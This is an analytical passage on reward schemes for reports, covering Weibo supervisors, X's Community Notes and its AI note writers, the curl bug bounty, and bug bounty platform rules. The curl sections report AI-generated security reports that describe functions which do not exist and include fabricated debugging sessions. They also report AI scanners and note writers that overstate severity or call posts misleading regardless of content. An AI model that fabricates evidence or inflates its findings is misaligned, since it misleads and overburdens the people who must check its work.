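Better evidence of how Weibo judges reports comes from a separate public channel for ordinary users. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System*, collected 11 million cases from 2012 to 2021, mostly about spam and verbal abuse. Weibo left 56% of them unanswered, nearly all spam. When Weibo or a jury of users decided a case, the person reporting won 58.5% of the time. The most successful frequent reporters, who spread their complaints over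 many accounts, won 73.7% of the time.

So Weibo did not accept every report it received, and 90% was a demanding target by comparison. Supervisors may have met it by choosing carefully or by reporting only obvious pornography, or staff may have judged their reports more leniently. However, Weibo often dismissed ordinary users' cases on procedural grounds, for instance because the person complaining was not the one insulted. When it judged a verbal abuse case on its merits, the accused won only 0.23% of the time. Of 25,489 appeals, 1.4% succeeded. If Weibo treated supervisors' reports similarly, few of the wrong ones that passed the first review would later have been removed from a supervisor's record.

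Even with a strict checker, supervisors can file doubtful reports, because the rule applies to their average success rate. A supervisor can file 400 reports of blatant pornography, all certain to succeed, and add 100 with an even chance. On average, 450 of the 500 will succeed, which is exactly 90%. The easy reports make up for the doubtful ones, so anyone who is comfortably above the limit and wants to climb the ranking gains from sending almost anything that might succeed. An AI company that scored its reviewers by their agreement with an existing safety filter would create the same incentive, and would also reward them for copying the filter's mistakes.

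Nobody has published a measurement of the supervisors' precision. Independent judges would have to examine a random sample of reported posts, including the deleted ones, and first agree on what counts as a correct report, because a true account of a death may still break the rules as a censor applies them. Political censorship also makes it impossible to isolate the effect of pay. Mao and colleagues assigned people at random to different pay rules, but at Weibo the payments coincided with a fine, a deletion campaign and a team of people who had volunteered to police others.

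### Other payments for reports

It is unclear whether the supervisor scheme still runs on its 2021 terms. Weibo now also pays users to write corrections to misleading posts. The system is similar to Community Notes on X, except that contributors there earn standing instead of money. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Wu, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 contributors and on 102,994 posts and 431,407 comments from 2023 to 2026. When the payments began, the number of contributors and corrections rose sharply. The quality of the corrections, which Wu rated with the help of a model, continued on its expected path. Each correction drew less engagement than expected, and there was no clear evidence that Weibo displayed more corrections than it would have without the payments.

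That result is more encouraging than the supervisors' experience, but it rests on a comparison with a projected trend, and other changes may have contributed. Writing a correction takes longer than filing a report, and anyone who sees the correction can judge it, so people may have less to gain from submitting bad ones. The contributors still complained that the work required a lot of checking and that Weibo's reviews were hard to understand.

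The Chinese state offers much larger sums for single reports. From December 2018, people could earn up to 600,000 yuan for reporting illegal publications, twice the previous maximum, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The internet regulator has also offered up to 100,000 yuan for a tip about "terrorist" content, and The Irrawaddy reported that it paid out 2 million yuan the year before. Rewards this large shift the incentive away from sending thousands of reports and toward making one sound serious.

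Private buyers pay for reports too. Inner Mongolia News (2026), in *25 Yuan for 500 Reports, Over a Thousand to Make an Account Disappear*, describes sellers who file mass complaints against accounts on short-video platforms, using evidence forged with AI. The advertised price is 0.05 yuan per report, close to what an average Weibo supervisor outside the top 100 earned per report. The sellers rely on platforms to remove videos quickly after a complaint, while the account owner has to spend time and money on an appeal. Some sellers also demand protection money from the owners.

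People also report unfairly without being paid. *Let's report our rivals* (Zhao and Chen, 2023) describes campaigns in which Chinese fan groups organise to report posts that they consider smears. In the public channel on Weibo, Zhao and Hu found 928 users who had repeatedly reported the same targets as one another. Some were fans of singers, and others may just have objected to the same posts. Together, the 928 users filed about 14,000 of the 11 million reports.

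## Community Notes, where contributors earn standing instead of money

X, formerly Twitter, also relies on its users to report misleading posts, but rewards them with standing instead of money. Members of its Community Notes programme write notes that correct posts, and rate notes by other members. Those with a good record earn the right to write notes, more influence over which notes appear, and a better chance that raters will see their own.

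Twitter launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted about 1.4 million enrolled users. In a typical month, only about 40,000 people write a note and about 605,000 write or rate one, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), which has since been updated with data to June 2026.

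### From a post to a published note

To join, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. New members can only rate notes. Under a rule Twitter introduced in 2022, they start with a rating impact of zero. This score rises when their ratings match a note's final verdict, and once it reaches five they can write notes. That December the company extended the rule to existing members, saying it had greatly improved the average note, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

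*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a note gets published. A contributor picks a post and writes a note, which at first only other contributors can see and rate as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If enough people with different viewpoints find it helpful, the note gets Helpful status and X shows it to everyone beneath the post. Ordinary users can also request a note, and when a post attracts enough requests, X alerts contributors whose earlier notes did well.

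Most notes never reach Helpful or Not Helpful status. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that, among notes written since the start of 2024, 87.1% still needed more ratings, 9.4% had Helpful status and 3.5% had Not Helpful status. Meta began testing a similar system in 2025 and had published 6% of its first 15,000 or so notes when Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* appeared.

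### How opposing raters decide

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish notes against its opponents and block notes against its own side. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The software records a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. As *Community Notes by X* explains, it then models each rating as the sum of four terms:

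rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

The first term, μ, is the general level of ratings across the programme. The second, i(rater), adjusts for people who are more generous or stricter than average. The last term, for viewpoint, is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's own helpfulness score, i(note), is what remains after accounting for these, and it generally has to reach about 0.4 for the note to appear.

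The software estimates each contributor's position by finding the numbers that best reproduce everyone's ratings, using no labels for who is on the left or the right.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. Two notes might then come out as follows:

| | Helpful ratings, larger camp | Helpful ratings, smaller camp | Overall support | Note's viewpoint | Helpfulness score |
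|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shared note | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

The one-sided note has more support but stays hidden because the model attributes much of that support to the raters' viewpoint. The real calculation is more complicated, and X runs several variants of it, but all are designed to find agreement across viewpoints.

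Agreement of this kind is only a stand-in for accuracy. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has warned that it works only if the raters are diverse, independent and acting in good faith. Still, in a 2024 study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals checked 205 notes about Covid-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. That figure measures precision on one subject and does not measure how many misleading posts went without a note.

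### What a weak note costs its author

A contributor who repeatedly writes notes that end up Not Helpful loses writing impact, the score for success as an author, and can temporarily lose the right to write. Contributors who write bad notes can also lose their influence as raters, because X scores notes in two rounds and leaves out ratings from contributors with poor records in the second.

An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula. Counting only notes with at least five ratings, an author's score is

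(share with Helpful status) − 5 × (share with Not Helpful status).

If the result is below zero, that person's ratings do not count in the second round. One rejected note therefore cancels out five successful ones, even if its writer deletes it. This affects the reporting threshold like a penalty five times the size of the reward. If writing took no effort, a note would be worth submitting only when its chance of success, given that it got a verdict, was above 5/6, or 83%.

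That is a high standard. In Purnell's data, which run from September 2025 to March 2026, 8.9% of notes written by people were rated Helpful and 4.1% Not Helpful. If the formula still applied, a contributor with 100 average notes would have gained about 9 points and lost more than 20. A contributor with 2 Helpful and 8 Not Helpful notes out of 100 would have gained 2 points and lost 40.

The penalty matters less than these figures suggest, because most notes never get a verdict, so their authors lose only time. Divisive notes are especially likely to go without one. If nearly all of a note's support comes from one side, it usually stays in the queue for more ratings, as Purnell explains, even if most raters liked it. An author who posts a true note that one side dislikes therefore risks little, but also has little to gain.

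Community Notes documentation also lists the author's record as one of the criteria for showing a note to raters. A good record therefore improves the next note's chance of getting a verdict, much as a high reputation score can help a security researcher on a bug bounty platform. A good record brings little public fame, because X hides contributors' identities. After X began hiding them, contributors wrote more often and their notes became more neutral, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review.

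Raters also have a score, which depends mostly on how often their ratings match the final verdict. Only ratings made in a note's first 48 hours count toward the score, and generally only those made before the verdict, so raters can't improve their scores by copying a known result. To be included in the second round, raters need a score of at least 0.66, which usually means matching about two verdicts in three. Rating an abusive note as helpful carries a heavy extra penalty.

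This gives careful people a reason to rate early, but also a reason to predict how others will rate, which is a problem with most schemes that reward agreement. Someone who believes a note is true but expects it to fail will score better by rating it unhelpful or not rating it. Nobody has measured how many raters do this, and many may never think about their score.

### Which misleading posts get a note

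Because nobody assigns the work, coverage depends on what interests contributors. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that they tend to choose posts by influential people with many followers, whereas professional fact-checkers more often look at smaller accounts. User requests don't fully correct this imbalance. Among 90,000 posts for which users had requested a note, those that a language model rated as more misleading were more likely to get one, but so were posts by people whom contributors had often corrected before.

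Politics strongly motivates contributors. They are more likely to judge a post misleading if it comes from a political opponent, and more likely to rate a note unhelpful if an opponent wrote it. But partisan motives may also be useful. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others did, with no notable fall in quality. The planet workers paid per mark also reported more, but with lower precision. The two groups differed in many ways besides their motives, so the comparison shows only that eagerness to report doesn't necessarily make reports worse.

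The bridging rule keeps many of these partisan disputes out of public view. In Purnell's data, only 5.7% of political notes written by people reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of all notes written by people. Some of the hidden political notes were surely bad, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. In their review of the research, Mohammadi and colleagues also report that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarising subjects. Raters are also less likely to judge notes about claims that take more effort to research, which can hold those notes back.

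People who dislike a note can organise against it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note corrected a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. It had reached Helpful status within about three hours but lost it about a day later, though the timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty other similar appeals by that channel and one other.

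Even successful notes often arrive late. One study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Waiting times may have shortened since. In Purnell's data, half of the human-written notes that received a verdict did so within 6.3 hours, although slow cases pulled the average up to about 20 hours. Such delays matter less when people label training data for an AI model, because a correct label is still useful the next day.

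### Whether publication keeps people writing

If standing and publication are the reward, contributors whose notes are published should be more likely to continue. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for publication, with those whose first note scored just below it. Near the threshold, whether a note is published depends largely on luck. Comparing all published and unpublished contributors would be misleading, because skilled and committed people are more likely both to succeed and to stay.

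They began with 134,525 first notes from January 2024 to June 2026 and based the main estimate on about 10,000 with scores close to the cutoff. They excluded the notes closest to the cutoff because X lets a published note's score fall to 0.39 before hiding it. They had only each note's final score, and some notes that ended below the cutoff had been visible earlier, so they also adjusted for whether X had ever shown the note.

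About 69% of newcomers whose notes fell just short of publication went on to write another. Publication appeared to raise this by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. When the study's first version came out in 2025, Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator that publication made people 5% more likely to write again, which he said seemed to support the idea that publication motivates them. With the newer data, he and his co-authors call the effect unclear.

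The method also covers only a single first note. A long run of unpublished notes might discourage people much more than one failure, and about nine notes in ten go unpublished. When a fault briefly stopped all notes from appearing on X in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, which suggests that visibility matters to some people. Those who kept contributing may not have noticed the fault.

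Newcomers have become less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The share of notes that X published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. This may have discouraged contributors, but other things changed over the same period. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 while the worldwide total shrank, and that their notes were far more likely than average to be rated helpful. Success may have kept them interested, or a more enthusiastic community may have written better notes.

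None of this can show the effect of paying contributors, because X has no comparable group of paid note writers. The nearest evidence is Wu's study of paid corrections on Weibo.

### AI writers and the queue for ratings

In 2025 X began letting developers enrol AI systems that find posts and write notes automatically. Producing one more note this way costs almost nothing, so from the earlier bounty example we would expect many weak notes.

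Purnell examined the first seven months of AI notes for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation. The number of AI notes rose from 93 in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. By March, AI systems were writing about one note in eight. People wrote roughly as many notes as before, so the AI notes mostly added to the total.

| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI writers | Human writers |
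|---|---|---|
| Notes | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share with Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share Helpful among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings per note | 55 | 81 |
| Ratings per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

The AI notes were twice as likely to succeed, even though they cost so little to write. Part of the gap arises because the table includes notes arguing that a post is *not* misleading, which X does not display. These make up about 18% of the notes by people. Leaving them out would raise the human success rate to 11% at most, still well below the AI rate of 18%. The AI writers also did better on political posts, where 15.8% of their notes reached Helpful status. Raters criticised the AI notes as biased or speculative less often, so the systems may be good at the neutral, well-sourced style that opposing camps can accept.

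Community Notes doesn't show that easily produced reports are harmless, because X restricted who could take part. Only 27 AI accounts had enrolled, and 24 of them wrote notes. X also allows each account only one note per post. Developers had some reason to be selective as well. Nathan Young, who built one of the systems, found that an early version produced too many mediocre notes, so he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. Quality still varied, and two accounts had success rates of 32% and 46% among notes that got a verdict, far below the human average.

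The systems were weakest at deciding whether a post needed a note. Some corrected obvious jokes with facts that were accurate but missed the point. Every AI note labelled its post misleading. Purnell attributes this to a technical limit, but X's instructions for developers list "not misleading" as an option, so the developers may have set their systems to look only for errors.

In 51% of the ratings that marked an AI note unhelpful, raters said no note was needed, compared with 42% for notes by people. The difference almost disappears as a share of all ratings, at about 16% for AI notes and 15% for human ones, because raters found AI notes unhelpful less often. Unnecessary notes are a burden whoever writes them, but software can produce them much faster. Only one person wrote more than 1,000 notes in the seven months, while seven AI accounts each wrote more than 2,000.

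The same volunteers rate all these notes. AI notes received 1.72 million ratings, which Purnell estimates took 43,100 hours at a minute and a half each. They received only 5% of all ratings but made up 14% of all Helpful notes. People have to rate some notes before they can write their own, but AI writers cannot rate notes, so they add to the queue without helping to clear it.

Purnell calculates that if raters had reached a verdict on 7,040 neglected AI notes, another 6,193 would have become Helpful. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes were as good as the ones with a verdict. Raters choose what to look at, and may have skipped many of those notes because they were dull or doubtful.

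In the 2026 update of their study, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of AI systems now write most of the Helpful notes, while people publish far fewer than they did at the programme's peak. Raters are therefore in shorter supply than writers. Purnell suggests recruiting AI raters and rewarding human ones with badges, extra features or free subscriptions, but warns that material rewards carry the greatest risk of gaming. If X gave subscriptions to the raters who most often matched the final verdict, raters would have a financial reason to guess how others would rate a note.

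## The curl bug bounty before and after the money stopped

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it and still leads its development, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a security flaw in curl, whereas AI note writers on X need permission. Until the end of January 2026, people who reported real flaws earned money.

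The curl project ran its bounty on HackerOne from April 2019. By the time the bounty closed, the curl team had confirmed 87 flaws and reporters had received more than $100,000. curl kept accepting reports afterwards but paid nothing for them, so the same team judged reports on the same program both with and without a reward. The comparison is weaker than the planet experiment because other things changed in the same months.

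### What the bounty bought

For most of its life the bounty worked well. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports in the first five and a half years. The team confirmed 73, about 15%, as vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Another 92 were ordinary bugs, and 311 were neither. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. The average award was $1,220.

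Five reporters collected 69% of the bounty money, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, found 25 of the 69 flaws that earned a reward. According to Stenberg, the best finders understood both curl's source code and the internet protocols involved, and looked for places where the code didn't match the protocols.

In later years the awards cost curl nothing, because the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source software, paid them and gave the project a share. The bounty still took up the team's time. That was tolerable while bad reports were obviously bad, since the team could usually dismiss them within minutes. But Stenberg warned even then that a long, good-looking report of a nonexistent flaw could take much longer to disprove.

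He also found that reporters normally rated a flaw several levels more serious than the team did. Some argued at length for a higher severity but seldom offered a fix. The rewards encouraged this because they increased with severity but not with help fixing the flaw. They can't be the whole explanation, because reports still rarely contained fixes eight months after the rewards ended, as Stenberg noted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for an October talk.

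### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

AI chatbots let people produce convincing reports without knowing much about curl. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports from the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", false reports generated with AI. Others looked suspiciously similar, but he couldn't tell whether AI had written them. About 5% of the year's reports up to that point had described real vulnerabilities, and the rate for the full year was below 5%.

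The October slides analyze one such report. It attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist and included a record of a debugging session that never took place, with an invented crash and invented contents for the computer's registers at that moment. This looked like the evidence a careful researcher would provide, so someone who knew the code had to check it.

The fall in the confirmation rate is based on small numbers. At two reports a week, a 5% rate means about three confirmed flaws in half a year, compared with about eight at the old rate. A shortfall that large would happen by chance only about one time in forty, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

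Curl had offered rewards since 2019 without this trouble, so the bounty alone cannot explain the fall. Chatbots had since made reports almost effortless to write. With an average award of $1,220 and a 5% chance of success, the average report was worth about $61 to its sender. Beginners' chances were surely worse than average, though they had little to lose. HackerOne lowers people's reputation when a project rejects their report as not applicable, but as Stenberg pointed out, someone new to the site could open another account a week later.

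### The triage time behind each real flaw

Stenberg's figures from July 2025 give a rough estimate of how much time false reports took. Three or four of the security team's seven members examined each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. When 15% of reports are real, the team has to examine about seven to find one vulnerability, which takes roughly 10 to 80 person-hours. When 5% are real, it has to examine 20, which takes 30 to 240 person-hours.

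The upper figures are too high for a typical case, because they are calculated as if four people spent three hours on every report, even those they could reject at a glance. They also leave out the value of the ordinary bugs that reporters found along the way. But some team members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one difficult report could use up all of it. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. In his weekly email of 27 December 2025, he mentioned a report of 736 lines.

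Producing a report costs the sender far less than checking it costs the recipient. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one. A real team would probably discard many findings faster, but even if checking cost a tenth of this estimate, the recipient would still pay far more than the sender.

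### Why curl did not charge a fee

Several people suggested making reporters pay a deposit, refunded if the report was sound. Stenberg thought this would probably slow the flood of reports significantly, but rejected it as hostile for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting deposits, and he considered handling money a nuisance in itself.

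A deposit is the penalty for rejection in the formula for the reporting threshold. One reader of his post proposed a $25 deposit, which would raise the threshold from about 0.1% to about 2% for a report that costs $1 to write and could earn the average award. People who knew their report was almost certainly worthless would stay away. Someone with the average 5% chance would still expect to gain about $36, so the deposit would not necessarily have driven away serious researchers, though a beginner with a real but doubtful finding might have hesitated.

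A larger problem is that the formula relies on the reporter's own estimate of the chance of acceptance. Stenberg believed that many senders sincerely thought they were helping, because marketing had led them to trust any AI output. These senders might gladly pay the deposit, at least until they had lost a few deposits. The planet experiment had the same problem, because workers may really have seen the dips they marked.

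The notice that ended the bounty was harsher about reporters. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes its conclusion that rewards give people "too strong incentives to find and make up "problems" in bad faith". Stenberg had warned that removing the money might not stop the flood of bad reports. He had also expected it to put off some skilled professionals, and thought the project might have to accept that loss.

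### Reports without rewards

On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for security reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg said it was too early to explain the fall and noted that AI slop had already arrived on GitHub, even though reports no longer earned money. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that reports had fallen substantially but wondered whether the move to GitHub was part of the reason.

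GitHub suited the team badly, partly because it had no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the reports came back.

| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Fewer than 2 | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 | About 5% |
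| September 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3 to 4 | – |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Down substantially | – |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 | 15% to 16% |
| Late October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 70 | – |

The September figure comes from *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and the April figure from Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026, which reported a new submission every 20 hours on average. Quality improved as volume grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, the same as before the slop or slightly higher, and wrote that slop was no longer a problem. More of the reports that weren't confirmed vulnerabilities also described a real bug.

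If each report had taken as long to check as in 2025, the triage time per real flaw would have returned to its old level of 10 to 80 person-hours. But good reports take longer because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg estimated the work at hours to days per issue in his October slides. There were also many more good reports. In *The pressure* (2026), from late May, he wrote that he was spending almost all his working days on security reports and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities with half the release cycle still to go, a record for the project.

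The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. The heavy volume of reports then returned, with about ten arriving each day for several days in October, according to his weekly email of 24 October. At the 2025 rate of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, a full week at that volume would take 105 to 840 person-hours, or 15 to 120 hours for each member of a team of seven. A higher confirmation rate reduces the time spent per real flaw found, but it does not increase the total time the team has available.

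On 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub while keeping more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg conceded that this would not reduce the work per report but hoped outsiders would share that work. However, the change gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He was less worried that someone might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly, because it was "basically unheard of" for researchers to understate a problem. Researchers evidently still exaggerated problems when there was no bounty to gain.

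curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in a long text written by AI. Stenberg regards such a summary as a test of whether the reporter understands the flaw. It raises the cost of a careless report without anyone having to handle money, although a reporter could ask an AI to write the summary as well.

### Money, platform or better tools

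The drop in February could have happened because money had been attracting the bad reports or, equally plausibly, because curl had moved reporting to GitHub. If rewards had been the main reason for reporting, the numbers should have stayed low when curl returned to HackerOne without them, but they doubled. Ending the bounty may still have kept away some of the people who sent the worst reports, and nobody can know how much slop would have arrived that spring if curl had still been paying.

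Stenberg credits better AI. When someone on Mastodon asked him what curl had changed to improve the reports, he replied, under his username bagder, that the project had changed nothing and that the change was in the tooling.

Report quality had begun to recover while the bounty was still running. According to his weekly email of 13 December 2025, curl received six reports that week, of which two were slop and one described a real vulnerability. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for the next release. Two weeks later, five were waiting. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that people with good tools were already reporting real flaws while slop was still coming in.

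Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects were also receiving more and better reports, and people from more than two dozen, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, said they were. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed the trend were probably the most likely to answer. Even so, curl's decision to stop paying could not have caused a change in reports to Firefox.

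In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence. They used AI models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 3,000 showed signs of AI involvement. Among the AI-involved reports that received a clear verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by 4.9 percentage points a quarter. The rise persisted after adjustment for the project and AI's role. But the share without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so some weak reports may not have been rejected yet.

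How reporters used AI also mattered. When AI had helped to reproduce a bug, the odds that maintainers would confirm it were more than twice as high, after adjusting for other differences between reports. Help with writing the report made no clear difference. Liu, Lyu and colleagues then submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs of their own, emphasizing reproduction and verification of each one. Maintainers accepted 70% of them, compared with about 26% of reports in the whole dataset. The choice of bugs and projects may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that careful people can report AI-discovered bugs without submitting slop.

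Better tools explain the improvement of 2026 more easily than the decline of 2025. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports and found no similar surge in the others, so a bounty and cheap AI were not enough by themselves to cause one. curl's fame may have made it an obvious target, and once people had begun to send it AI reports, publicity about the problem may have drawn in others. A better test of the bounty's effect would be to bring the rewards back for a few months and see whether the low-quality AI reports returned, though an exhausted team would understandably be reluctant to try it.

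Money was also not the only reward. A confirmed vulnerability receives a CVE, an entry in an international catalogue of security flaws, and curl credits the person who found it. Stenberg describes one reporter who wanted a CVE for a flaw that the team considered too far-fetched. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again in May and June, then sided with the team. The original report dated from December, when the bounty was still running, so money may have been part of the motive. Stenberg declined to guess.

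### Forty-five claims from a scanner with nothing to win

Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service uses AI to search important open-source programs for security flaws. The curl project joined at the end of October 2026. Early on 5 November, with no bounty on offer, the curl team received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reported the team's verdicts. Five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last one was backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

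| | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports, April 2019 to late 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Reports to curl in 2026 | 15% to 16% in April | About 43% | About 40% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

OSS-Scanner's findings were confirmed as vulnerabilities less often than bounty hunters' reports had been before the slop arrived. Yet 91% of its findings pointed to a real problem, compared with 35% of theirs. The scanner's confirmation rate was low because it found real defects but mislabeled most of them as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap is also due to the curl team, which had recently become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability and now treated the most improbable cases as plain bugs.

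A bounty gives people an obvious reason to call a bug a vulnerability, but OSS-Scanner's results show that the same exaggeration can occur without a bounty. Bugs and vulnerabilities are hard to tell apart because the difference depends on whether anyone would ever use curl in the way an attack requires. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that AI systems were still bad at making this distinction and at rating severity, and that human reporters were too. Anthropic also had little to lose from a wrong label, since curl's maintainers did the sorting, and a long list of vulnerabilities is good publicity for a company that sells AI.

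Other unpaid searches had similar results. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the team cut these to one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty problems it classed only as bugs, and nearly all of those were real. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, later spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues of varying severity. As of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

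Most of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings concerned situations no user had ever run into, but the maintainers still had to read every report and fix the bugs. Two weeks after the email, eleven bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

He had good reason not to leave at once. In September, before curl joined the service, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The old bounty would have paid a little under $5,000 for that flaw and about $2,500 in total for the five low-severity ones.

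## Bug bounty platforms: inflated severity, duplicates and filters

curl's old rewards followed rules that most bug bounties share. The price of a flaw depended on its severity, and only the first person to report it got paid. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, runs programmes on similar terms for many other organisations and also scores each researcher's record. These rules help organisations control what they spend, but they also give researchers reasons to exaggerate, rush and split up their reports.

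### What a severity label is worth

In July, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) published a new list of bounties that replaced ranges with a fixed amount for each severity level and set much higher amounts for an invitation-only group of researchers with a good record.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
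| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher who persuades GitHub that a low-severity flaw is medium earns eight times as much. The severity rating also counts towards an invitation to the better-paid group, which requires one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub used to have payment ranges, which let it pay an intermediate amount for a borderline case. It switched to fixed payments because the ranges left researchers unsure what they would earn and made extra work for staff, but each borderline decision now makes a bigger difference to the payment.

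Some people claim the highest severity for trivial findings. *From Reviewers' Lens* reproduces a HackerOne report whose submitter rated it critical because a website accepted a certain type of web request. The evidence was a demonstration that had already appeared in an earlier report, and the recipient closed the new one as spam. Stenberg saw milder exaggeration all the time at curl. It is hard to say how common exaggeration is elsewhere, because measuring it requires both the reporter's severity rating and the recipient's, and published figures usually give only one rating for each flaw.

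Bounty programs can leave less room for argument by basing the price partly on where a flaw is, which is much harder to dispute than how dangerous it is. Google sorts its products and websites into tiers by how much damage a flaw there could do, and pays most for flaws in the top tier. But this gives researchers less reason to examine the lower tiers, where a serious flaw may still exist.

### Racing to report first

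If an organisation paid everyone who reported the same flaw, one person could collect several payments by having friends report it too. Paying only the first reporter prevents this, but anyone who takes time to check a suspicion may lose the payment to someone who reports it sooner.

Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of having found a medium-severity flaw at GitHub, writing the report costs $50, and rejection carries no penalty. Sending the report immediately is worth $550 on average. Checking first would save the $50 if the flaw turned out not to be real, but it would take two days, during which there is a 20% chance that someone else reports the flaw. The average gain would fall to $465, even before counting the two days of work. The penalty for a rejected report would have to be just over $120 for checking first to be worth as much.

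HackerOne gives partial credit to some researchers who report a flaw that someone else reported first. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns seven reputation points, and a duplicate earns two if it is sent before the first report is resolved or public. A researcher who sends a duplicate after the first report has become public loses five points, which gives people a reason to read published reports before sending their own.

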